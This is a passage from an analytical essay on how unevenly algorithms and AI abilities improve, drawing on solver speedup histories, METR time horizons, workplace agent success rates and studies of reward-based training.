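| Chess | rating points | 1994–2021 | 274 points | 941 points | roughly 10–20% |
| Go | rating points | 2012–2017 | not separated | 3,300 points with hardware | 36% |
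| Image classifiers | training computation | 2012–2019 | 11 (trend) | 44 | 39% |
| Language models | training computation | 2012–2023 | 32 per decade (trend) | 3,360 | 72% |
| Simulated magnets | simulation speed | 1970–1995 | 1,000 | 10 million | not known |

Rating points already behave like logarithms, so the shares for chess and Go are ratios of rating points. The chess figure is rough because Rybka 3's jump in 2008 was worth 80 to 200 points, depending on the rating list. The Go figure is for the first AlphaGo and includes the gain from its extra hardware.

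### How far to trust the shares

The largest step's share of the gain depends on the number of steps, because with k steps it must be at least 1/k. Bixby's slides list six steps between versions of Gurobi from 2009 to 2015, with factors from 1.3 to 2.4 and a total of 38.6. The largest step supplied 24% of the gain, slightly more than the 22% for CPLEX, although no Gurobi version stood out. Six equal steps would have supplied 17% each. CPLEX had eleven steps, which would have supplied 9% each if equal, so its largest step was well above an equal share. Its three largest steps together supplied half of the total gain, which puts CPLEX near the border between smooth and lumpy.

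Each step in these figures is also a release, which can combine many ideas, as CPLEX 6.5 did. If the developers had spread those ideas evenly over five releases, the largest step would have been the 5.5-fold speedup of 1994, with a share of 17%. Koch and colleagues explain that nobody can divide the credit between a solver's features, because one simplification often makes another possible, and when a feature is switched off, the others supply part of its effect. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) likewise concludes that no single technique explains the progress of solvers.

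The figure for language models is uncertain for a different reason. If many small innovations accounted for the gap between 3,360 and the usual estimate of 22,000, the transformer's share would fall to 59%. Progress in language models would still be far lumpier than in integer programming.

### Smooth averages of abrupt changes

Grace called algorithmic progress "incremental", while Sherry and Thompson found "large, but infrequent improvements". Both can be right, because Grace mostly looked at working software, often averaging results over many instances, and Sherry and Thompson looked at individual theoretical discoveries.

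Suppose a solver is tested on ten instances, and each year for ten years a different instance becomes 1,000 times faster to solve in a single leap. Every instance has a largest-step share of 100%, but the geometric mean of the speedups rises by a factor of 1,000^(1/10), or about 2, every year, so a plot of the average shows steady doubling.

Progress on real instances can be nearly as abrupt. In the solving times that Grace reproduces from Marques-Silva, solving the SAT instance bf1355-638 became about 180,000 times faster between 1994 and 2001, including any contribution from hardware. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of that gain came in the first two years. Grace's competition data also contain both patterns. The average solving time fell fairly modestly, but the changes for individual instances were spread almost evenly between no improvement and near-total improvement.

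The textbook record would also look less lumpy if averaged. Sherry and Thompson counted 163 improvements, mostly over about 80 years, so an average over all 113 problem classes would change about twice a year. It still wouldn't be smooth, because a class can gain hundreds of powers of ten at once when it gets its first algorithm that runs in less than exponential time.

Averaging smooths progress only when different ideas help different instances at different times. A general method that helps most instances at once can cause a jump even in a broad average. A language model's loss is averaged over a huge number of words, yet the transformer accounts for most of the gain because it improved predictions on nearly all kinds of text. CPLEX 6.5 stands out in an average over more than a thousand optimization models for a similar reason.

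### Thresholds and ceilings

Many instances improve abruptly because they cross a threshold between unsolvable and solvable. At a million combinations a second, trying all 2⁴⁵ combinations of 45 yes-or-no decisions would take a little over a year. If a new idea settles a third of the decisions before the search starts, 2³⁰ combinations remain, and the search takes 18 minutes. For an easier instance with 24 decisions, the same idea cuts the time from 17 seconds to 0.07 seconds. The idea makes the hard search about 33,000 times faster and the easy one 256 times faster, although it settles a third of the decisions in both.

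Koch and colleagues describe an earlier comparison that shows the same pattern in real solvers. Between 1997 and 2002, CPLEX became about 12 times faster on average over 758 instances. It became 528 times faster on average on the instances that had taken the older version more than 27 hours. Picking instances on which the old version did badly exaggerates the contrast, but probably not by enough to explain a 44-fold difference.

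Ceilings make progress lumpy by limiting the number of possible improvements. The maximum subarray problem had room for only a few between n³ steps and n steps, and researchers found three of them within five years. Progress then had to stop, as it does once a solver can finish an integer program in a single node.

A proof can establish a lower bound for sorting by comparisons, but outside mathematics it's hard to tell whether progress has reached a limit or only paused. Grace quotes two specialists who, in 2012, thought progress in language and speech software was levelling off well below human ability. One of them, Roger Moore, thought error rates in transcribing conversation were approaching a limit of 20 to 50%. Speech recognition has since become far more accurate than that.

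### Ideas that wait for software or hardware

Some jumps come when developers finally put old ideas to use. CPLEX 6.5 is the clearest case, and Bixby's history helps explain why its ideas went unused for so long. The solvers of the 1970s were good enough to dominate the market, which reduced the pressure to replace them. They were also closed systems. To add cutting planes, researchers needed to call a linear programming solver repeatedly from their own programs, which was awkward with the most powerful solvers of the time. CPLEX was designed so that other programs could call it, which made such experiments much easier.

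Jumps are hard to predict even when there is a stock of unused theory. Bixby thinks that even the leading specialists, if asked before 1998, would have denied that a solver with default settings could soon handle so many real integer programs. Some theory also stays unused because attempts to apply it have failed. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan used the ellipsoid method to prove that linear programs can be solved by an algorithm that is fast in theory. Grötschel and Nešetřil report that, despite serious attempts, nobody has made the method perform satisfactorily in practice.

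Other ideas can't be used until machines improve. In the 1960s, a branch-and-bound program for the IBM 7094 could store its search only on tape, so it had to follow each branch to the bottom before backing up, even when another branch looked more promising. The computers of the 1970s removed that restriction, and developers could then write better rules for choosing where to search next.

AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, combined an old method with new hardware. Its error rate in a major competition was about 15%, while everyone else's was about 25%. Yann LeCun, who had developed the same type of network decades earlier, wrote in an email quoted by Grace that the method was "my good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. He gave most of the credit to a very efficient program for graphics processors, which could train the network in about a week on one machine. That let the team spend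 eight months trying out improvements.

Yet the number field sieve also outperformed older methods only on large computations, and the factoring record didn't jump when it arrived. The difference may come from when researchers adopted each idea. They adopted the sieve near the crossover, so its advantage grew gradually, whereas an idea adopted long after the crossover produces a large gain at once.

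Part of the transformer's gain came at once, and the rest came as training runs grew. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the transformer overtook the older LSTM design at around 10¹³ operations, far below the size of leading training runs in 2017. They estimate a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 scale, including some later refinements. So even if the transformer's 72% share is right, at most 53% of the total gain could have come at once in 2017.

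### The choice of scale, and the effort invested

Whether a history looks lumpy also depends on the scale. Gurobi's first step, from version 1 to version 2, was a speedup of 2.4 out of a total of 38.6. Its share of the gain can be:

- 4%, if you add up speedup factors (1.4 of the 37.6 gained)
- 24%, on a logarithmic scale
- 60%, if you count the running time saved (58 of the 97 seconds saved on a task that first took 100)

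The logarithmic scale is the fairest default because it treats a doubling the same whenever it happens. But a user may care more about meeting a deadline. If a hospital has to plan its shifts by Monday morning, cutting the computation from four weeks to two doesn't help, while cutting it from two weeks to a day helps a great deal.

Effort is the hardest cause to measure. Grace argued that the number of people working on a problem usually changes little over a few years, so a jump within that time probably has another cause. This is reasonable for an established field such as SAT solving, but it fails when a large organisation enters a small field, as DeepMind did in Go, or when someone spends a lot of computing time on an old factoring challenge.

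Over longer periods, changes in effort can be large. Grace notes that the US Department of Defense roughly doubled its annual funding for biometrics between 2007 and 2011, from $377 million to $770 million. Face recognition also became more accurate in the 2000s, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement was due to the funding.

Heavy investment might make progress smoother, as Christiano argues, because competitors pick up good ideas sooner. The solver market is a partial counterexample, since companies had sold integer programming software for decades before 1998 but had left many published ideas unused. Smoothness may depend on whether people invest in the particular ideas that would help, which is harder to observe than total spending.

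### Simulated magnets: seven powers of ten against three

In physics simulation, algorithms have one of the largest reported leads over hardware. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers sped up simulations of "model spin systems" by three powers of ten, while better theory and algorithms added another seven. Grace quotes these figures from the second volume of *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, a 2004 report for the US Department of Energy by David Keyes and colleagues.

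A spin system is a simple model of a magnet, a grid of arrows that point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. The traditional simulation considers one arrow at a time and flips it with a probability that depends on its neighbours and the temperature. This becomes very slow near the temperature at which the magnet loses its magnetism, because the arrows form large aligned patches that hardly change when arrows are flipped one by one. *More on importance sampling Monte Carlo methods for lattice systems* (Landau and Binder, 2021) describes methods that flip whole clusters of related arrows together. *Monte Carlo Simulations in Statistical Physics* (Janke, 2012) reports that these methods drastically reduce the slowdown.

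The improvement grows with the size of the grid. The number of passes through the grid needed to reach a fresh arrangement grows roughly as the square of the grid's width with single flips, but very little with cluster flips. On a grid 1,000 arrows wide, the gain could therefore reach a factor of hundreds of thousands, or more than five of the seven powers of ten. That would make progress in this domain very lumpy. But the quoted totals come without a grid size or a breakdown by step, so the table lists no share for this improvement.

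There are also reasons to distrust the total. The report's first volume calls for "new investments" in scientific computing, and Grace suspected that its authors had chosen examples to display progress. The passage with the figures also appeals to the authority of David Landau, who specializes in these simulation methods and co-wrote the chapter on cluster flips. The speedup may well be real, but it's weak evidence about physics simulation in general. In the same report's fusion energy example, hardware contributed about as much as other improvements.

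### Why hardware and algorithms seem to keep pace

Spin systems are unusual, because in other fields hardware and algorithms often seem to contribute similar amounts. *Algorithmic progress in language models* surveys several fields and finds that better algorithms have often had the same effect as doubling the available computation every one to two years. That rate is close to Moore's law, the coincidence that puzzled Robin Hanson.

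The match is looser than it sounds. On a logarithmic scale, these are the algorithmic gains as a percentage of the hardware gains:

| Domain | Algorithmic gain relative to hardware |
| --- | --- |
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | 73% |
| SAT, about 2000–2019 | about 100% |
| Linear programming, 1988–2004 | 110% |
| Integer programming, 2001–2020 | 131% |
| Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 158% |
| Simulated magnets, 1970–1995 | 233% |

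Some close matches also depend on which hardware figure people use. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) puts the speedup in integer programming at 780,000-fold from software (1991 to 2015) and about 570,000-fold from hardware (1993 to 2015), or roughly 450 billion-fold together. But Bixby estimated in the same year that new software on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times as fast as 1991 software on a new machine. With a software factor of 1.1 million, that implies a hardware factor of only about 2,750. The larger hardware figure means growth of 83% a year, which is more plausible for supercomputers with ever more processors than for the machine a company runs its solver on. With Bixby's figures, algorithms contributed 176% as much as hardware, rather than a nearly equal amount.

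Hanson considered several explanations for whatever match remains. One is that hardware and algorithms are both digital technologies, but other digital technologies haven't improved as fast. Another is that better algorithms might drive chip design, though Hanson had seen little sign of this. Hanson preferred a third, that faster machines let researchers test more ideas, and later added that they may also make known methods with high overhead worth using. The tape-bound solvers of the 1960s and AlexNet fit this explanation well.

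Others have suggested a common cause, such as how fast researchers learn from one another. But a cause that general should have made many other technologies improve just as quickly.

Single processors have improved more slowly since the mid-2000s, while the number of processors working in parallel has kept growing. If Hanson's preferred explanation is right, progress should therefore have slowed for algorithms that work step by step and continued for parallel ones. Linear programming fits this fairly well. Bixby saw almost no progress in the standard algorithms after 2004, simplex is hard to run in parallel, and the recent advances came from methods designed for graphics processors. Integer programming fits less well. By its makers' own figures, Gurobi became 38.6 times faster in about six years after 2009, when single processors were already improving more slowly.

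Selection could explain much of the coincidence without any causal link. Sherry and Thompson's sample is the best check, because textbook authors chose the problem classes for teaching, not for their speedups. On a logarithmic scale, the median class improved 21%, 50% or 89% as much as hardware, depending on input size. Few classes are near the median, so even the figure for large inputs is weak evidence of a match. The hardware rate falls in a wide gap between the classes that barely improved and those that improved enormously.

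The domains people measure are likely to be ones that improve at a moderate rate. People seldom study speedups on a problem whose algorithms never get faster. If a problem suddenly becomes easy, it soon stops being a useful benchmark, and competition organisers replace it with something harder. Long records therefore tend to come from problems that stay difficult but on which new methods keep making progress, such as chess and integer programming. This selection would keep very low and very high rates out of the comparison even if hardware had no effect on algorithms.

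Selection probably explains more of the match than Hanson's account does, although the two are compatible. Selection can't explain why particular methods became useful only when faster machines arrived. But it means someone who picks a new problem class shouldn't assume its algorithms will improve about as fast as hardware.

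## How uneven the abilities of current AI systems are

Solvers and chess engines each do one kind of task, but a language model attempts many kinds with the same parameters. If methods for those tasks improve at different speeds, one model could be strong at some and weak at others. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) described such a pattern. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they still struggled to count objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in long workflows. Models have improved a lot since then, so those examples may be out of date, but newer measurements also show large gaps.

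### Domains, tasks and attempts

An AI system can be uneven between domains, between similar tasks in one domain, and between repeated attempts at a single task. Here are invented success rates for one system on eight tasks:

| Domain | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 90% |
| Judging research | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

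The overall success rate p is 60%. If each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0, the variance of the results is p(1 − p) = 0.24. It splits exactly into three parts:

- Between domains: 0.09. Each domain's average is 0.3 away from the overall average, and 0.3² = 0.09.
- Between tasks in a domain: 0.10. This is the average squared distance between a task's success rate and the average of its domain.
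- Between attempts: 0.05. This is the average of p(1 − p) for the individual tasks, which is zero for any task that the system always or never solves.

Measuring how reliably a system solves each task requires several attempts at every task. With only one attempt each, a score of 50% could mean that the system always solves the same half of the tasks, or that it has a 50% chance of solving each one. The difference matters when users can retry. Five attempts at a task with a 20% success rate give a 67% chance of at least one success, but retrying doesn't help with a task the system can't do.

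### Human time as a yardstick

The table still doesn't show that the system is jagged. If the programming tasks take a person ten minutes and the judging tasks take a week, the judging tasks may simply be harder. We need a measure of difficulty that applies to both domains.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the time a skilled person needs. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. The usual calculation assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, which gives a formula like this:

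success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the horizon, and b measures how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks and on 80% of 3-hour tasks, so a horizon means little without its success rate.

The measure has become very noisy for the best models. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The collection contained few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that even its updated collection had few tasks the latest models couldn't do,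 and that it was important to define which kinds of task to measure.

Multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor doesn't always make the task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Quite a small improvement could take a model quickly through that range and look like a sudden jump on METR's graph.

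Using people as the standard is also somewhat arbitrary, because human abilities are uneven too. A person needs several minutes to multiply two 20-digit numbers by hand but recognises a friend's face almost instantly. This can be part of the reason an AI system looks uneven when tasks are measured by how long they take people.

### Work that needs judgment

METR's earlier tasks were meant to capture the skills of software engineering and research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated that work with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article.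 In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Those results don't convert easily into hours, so it's hard to say how far judgment lags behind coding. They are also judgments by METR's staff, who may have high or idiosyncratic standards for evaluations.

### What agents complete at work

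OpenAI has measured its agents on tasks that its own researchers gave them. These are its estimates of how often the agents finished without human help, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. Taken at face value, this means the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. But the mix of tasks also changed, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, so part of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

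The kind of task affected success more than its length did. Doubling the length lowered the October success rate by 11 percentage points, but the rate was 54 points higher for monitoring training runs (79%) than for writing the code that runs and serves models (25%). That gap is evidence of uneven abilities only to the extent that people find the two kinds of task about equally hard, and monitoring a training run may well be easier for people too. But researchers presumably stop giving agents tasks they keep failing, which would make agents' abilities look more even than they are.

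The success rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. For an earlier report, in September, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided successes, as the table does, therefore gives a much lower rate than counting every task that eventually succeeded.

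OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' research judgment. According to The Rundown AI, when asked about particular ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they said people had come up with them. But they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of AI abilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

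These workplace results look much worse than METR's. If success falls steadily with each doubling of task length, OpenAI's October figures put the 50% horizon at a little over two hours, compared with METR's estimate of about 12 hours for a model released eight months earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found an even larger gap at an 80% success rate, with horizons extrapolated from METR's data 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that influential forecasts based on such data greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

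It is probably true that a benchmark horizon overstates what an agent can do unaided in an office.

However, the two measures cover different work. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, but a researcher's request may depend on background that the agent lacks. OpenAI's October figures also count any task that needed human help as a failure. Naam's comparison relies on extrapolated horizons because METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models well.

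### The best score for a given amount of training

These measurements compare abilities at one date or over a few months. To compare progress by domain, we would want to separate the effect of more computation from the effect of better methods, as researchers have done for solvers. The closest equivalent for AI is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026). It uses six benchmarks, with collected results for about 5,000 existing versions of language models and new tests of more than 2,000 others.

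For each benchmark they asked how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining computation. They didn't use the highest score, because a single odd result could distort it. They used the level that 98% of models with that much computation stay below, and fitted this curve:

attainable score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the number of operations used in pretraining. The curve starts near y₀, rises with more computation, and levels off at y₀ + L. The fitting method penalises a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, to keep the curve near the top of the scores.

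Moving along the curve shows the gain from using more computation. If the whole curve rises, developers are getting better results from the same amount of computation, as when a new solver runs on an old machine. Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and checked whether it still held in the next. If it does, about 20 of every 1,000 newer models should fall above it.

| Benchmark | Subject | Attainable score at 10²⁴ operations | Curve over time |
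| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 83% | some early change |
| BBH | varied reasoning problems | 70% | stable |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge of many subjects | 56% | stable |
| MATH Level 5 | difficult contest mathematics | 54% | kept rising |
| MuSR | reasoning in several steps | 54% | stable |
| GPQA | advanced science questions | 42% | stable |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models scoring below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above it. At face value, developers improved on the stable benchmarks mainly by using more computation, and on mathematics also by using computation more efficiently.

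Straight after pretraining, the models already scored close to the attainable level on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and instruction following, so the later stages of training could improve those two abilities much more.

Methods may have improved a good deal even where the curve looked stable. The first period ended in June 2024 and the next three lasted three months each, so each check covered only a short time ahead. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given score to a third each year, and ten times as much computation raises a score by 15 points. Three months of better methods would then add less than two points, which would be easy to miss. The last period ended in March 2025, when reasoning models were still fairly new. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training was worth about as much as a ninefold increase in pretraining, based on a test of PhD-level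 science questions, a subject in which Zhang and colleagues found a stable curve.

The curve also covers only the models in the collection, most of which have publicly available weights. If a developer had a much better method but didn't publish its models, the attainable score would be higher than the curve shows. Leaked test questions could have the opposite effect by making models appear to improve at mathematics, although Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of this in leading models' scores on a 2025 mathematics contest.

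### New tasks, fewer tokens, more reliable success

A newer model can get a higher score because it solves tasks that the older one never could, because it needs fewer tokens (words or parts of words that it reads and writes), or because it succeeds more reliably. An invented comparison with five attempts per task shows all three:

| Task | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 of 5, using 2 million tokens | 5 of 5, using 500,000 tokens |
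| B | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| C | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If the test stopped every attempt at one million tokens, A would look like a task that only the newer model can do.

To avoid that mistake, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the token limits in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute. Their main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Each model attempted every task five times under each set of conditions, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. The five benchmarks covered programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and the team added earlier data from two cybersecurity tests.

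With large token budgets, the newer models usually solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably. A test with a low fixed token limit can therefore miss much of the difference between generations. Scores on mathematics, command-line work and expert questions kept rising well beyond the usual limits, while extra tokens helped less on some other benchmarks.

How a model used its extra tokens also mattered. Letting it submit several answers helped on every benchmark. Telling it whether each answer was correct helped most on the expert questions and on one of the two programming benchmarks. Part of the measured unevenness between domains therefore comes from the rules of the test, and when a model is used for real work, there is often nobody to tell it that an answer is wrong.

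Five attempts can show that a model's reliability varies, but not that the model can't solve a task. A model that solves a task 10% of the time will fail all five attempts 59% of the time. Some tasks that seem to go from unsolved to solved, as optimisation instances did for Koch and colleagues, may only have gone from rarely to often solved. Some samples were also small. The mathematics benchmark had only 12 tasks, so each was worth about eight percentage points.

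### Gans's bridge

Differences in AI performance between similar tasks are harder to explain than differences between domains. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares an AI system to a bridge whose pylons are questions it can answer correctly. For a question that falls between pylons, the system has to work out an answer from the nearest ones. It is least reliable in the middle of a long span, where the question is far from any it can answer correctly.

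Suppose a bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If spans longer than 6 metres are unsafe on average, an engineer's figure of 5 metres is falsely reassuring. Statisticians call this difference between the two averages the inspection paradox.

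In the full model, the questions lie along a line and the correct answer changes randomly from one to the next. For a question at x, between known questions at c and d, the expected squared error is:

error = (x − c)(d − x) / (d − c)

In a gap of length X between known questions, the error is zero at either end, X/4 in the middle, and X/6 on average. If known questions are scattered at random with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen question averages 2/λ. A user's average error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap. A user who can't tell where the gaps are should rely on the system only if they can tolerate that average error. A user who can tell could use it only for the safe questions.

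Gans argues that scaling makes a system better without making it relatively more even. With twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the walk is still over the long ones. This assumes that new knowledge is spread in the same way as old knowledge. If builders put all the new pylons in the long spans, the bridge would have one span of 2 metres for every three of about 2.7, and the span under the walker would average 2.5 metres instead of 3.4. Developers who look for failures and train on them do something similar.

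The paradox also depends on how evaluators take their average. An engineer who tested the bridge at randomly chosen spots would get an average of 6.8 metres, the same as the walker. Benchmarks test individual questions, so the paradox makes them misleading only if their questions are closer to what the AI system knows than users' questions are. This is plausible because developers train AI systems with well-known benchmarks in mind, but the mathematical model assumes the gaps without explaining where they come from.

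### An imperfectly learned lower layer

Tsiokos (2026) looked for a cause in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, using networks small enough to check against exact answers. In each round of an artificial game, four weights go into five slots. If the total in slot 1 is low, it turns a hidden switch off, and if it is high, it turns the switch on. A total in between leaves the switch as it was. The switch determines the probabilities of a low, middle or high total in the next round:

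| Switch | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Predicting these probabilities takes a lower-level skill, adding up the weights, and a higher-level one, keeping track of the switch. Tsiokos trained the networks only to predict the probabilities, then tested which totals simple classifiers could recover from the networks' internal numbers. The classifiers recovered slot 1's total 97 to 98% of the time, but the other slots' totals only 5 to 10% of the time.

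Ignoring the other slots is sensible because they don't affect the prediction. The weakness was near the boundaries between low, middle and high, where most of the misread totals were. There, a small mistake in the sum can flip the switch the wrong way, and the error can persist through any number of middle totals afterwards.

The networks' average error on ordinary sequences was less than 0.0003 bits, which gave almost no sign of how badly they could fail. On sequences that Tsiokos constructed to find failures, the largest error was about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the differences between the predicted and correct probabilities. The two rows of the table differ by the same amount, so in the worst cases the networks did about as badly as if they had the switch completely wrong.

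Teaching the lower skill directly helped but didn't remove all the failures. When Tsiokos trained networks to calculate the totals as well, they still made some mistakes. Passing those totals to the part that made the prediction cut the number of misread cases by a factor of 1.3 to 17. The form of the totals also mattered. Networks misread 0 to 2 cases when they were given the exact totals as separate categories, compared with 10 to 317 when they were given the same totals as ordinary numbers.

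The network could also get worse at a skill it had already learned. When one of its components added perfectly, a single training step on the prediction task made some totals wrong, unless Tsiokos stopped that step from changing the component. If large models behave similarly, training on one task could cause errors in a simpler skill that other tasks rely on. Nobody has yet tested this in a large language model, where researchers seldom know which intermediate results a task requires.

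## Do these histories predict which AI abilities advance fastest?

Nobody can work out from the history of factoring what a language model will be good at next year. But the speedup histories might still help to predict which AI abilities will advance fastest, by the following argument:

1. Problem classes improve at very different rates, and the differences last.
2. The causes of those differences, such as ceilings, cheap checking of answers and invested effort, also differ between AI tasks.
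3. The abilities of one general model are separate enough for the differences to survive.
4. Test scores track the abilities that people care about.

If all four premises are true, AI systems will stay uneven, and people can partly predict where they will be strong. The most serious counter-evidence is against premise 3. A language model's abilities often improve together, whereas finding a better way to factor numbers doesn't improve a sorting algorithm.

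### Lasting differences, and a weak analogy

Rates of improvement differ across the textbook problem classes in Sherry and Thompson's study, but those differences may not last. Linear programming algorithms improved quickly until 2004 and then slowed sharply, while progress on the minimum spanning tree problem resumed in 2026 after more than twenty years without any. A class that has reached a proven limit will not improve further. For the others, the past rate is a poor guide to the next decade, and knowing why a class improved or stalled is more useful.

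Even the reasons for past progress may not apply to AI. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Cotra (2021) described extrapolating algorithmic progress from Grace's survey and from Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers. A commenter, MaxRa, objected that fields like SAT, factoring and linear optimisation seem "only weakly analogous" to the development of general thinking. MaxRa argued that hundreds of researchers in those fields study specific problems in great depth to get slightly better solutions, while general AI depends more on a few pioneers who frame the problem correctly and find fairly simple new designs.

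The objection has some merit. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone accounts for most of the efficiency gain in language models. But clause learning was also a fairly simple idea, and it improved SAT solvers enormously, so the contrast isn't sharp.

One reply is that the fields don't need to be alike. Someone guessing how an unfamiliar field will develop is better off knowing the records of many fields than of none, and those records at least give a range for what is typical. A day before the objection, Cotra had made the related point that the trend may already reflect reasons to expect faster progress, if past progress included similar insights.

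These histories only loosely bound how fast AI abilities could advance. The classic fields range from decades without progress to a millionfold speedup in five years, and almost any path AI abilities could take would fall within that range. The histories are therefore more useful for judging extreme forecasts than for ranking one ability above another, which requires looking at the causes of progress.

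### Training on answers that a program can check

Of the causes, easy checking has the most direct evidence. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. In mathematics, a program can set the reward by comparing the model's final answer with the correct one.

Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. A simple method gives each right attempt a rating of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one a rating of −0.25, then uses these ratings to adjust the parameters. If all eight attempts fail, every rating is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

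No program can mark an essay or a research plan this way, so developers use a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning for reasoning is strongest where a reward can be checked. The check can be imperfect as long as a higher reward means better work.

Progress in mathematics and programming fits this. Zhang and colleagues found that mathematics was the subject in which scores kept rising for the same amount of pretraining. In *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, Kaliaperumal (2026) reports that scores on a standard set of real software repairs rose from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026. But the timing alone can't show that checking caused these gains, because labs also invest most where they can measure progress.

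Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked at how far gains in mathematics spread. They tested more than 20 models and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics problems in two ways, either rewarding right answers or having it imitate a stronger model's solutions. These are the average scores, with the imitation version that did better at mathematics:

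| Tests | Before training | Rewarded for right answers | Imitating solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 28% | 54% | 50% |
| Other reasoning | 30% | 51% | 45% |
| Other tasks | 46% | 53% | 21% |

With rewards, scores on the four other reasoning tests rose by an average of 21 points, nearly as much as in mathematics, but most of that gain came from one planning test, where the score rose from 11% to 65%. On the other three tests, which covered science, programming and medicine, the average gain was just under 10 points. Instruction-following scores rose by less than one point.

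Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the effect of the training problems from the effect of the reward. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. The last column shows how often another AI model preferred the trained model's replies to those of an early GPT-4.

| Prompts and reward | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
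| No extra training | 72% | 59% | 27% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 80% | 83% | 64% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 79% | 81% | 66% |
| Chat, reward model | 79% | 82% | 79% |

Training a model on mathematics problems with checked answers raised its programming score by 24 points, although the problems included almost no programming. Its conversation score also rose, but levelled off well below that of the model trained on chat. The gap was wider on a second conversation test, where the model trained on mathematics scored 30% and the model trained on chat scored 61%.

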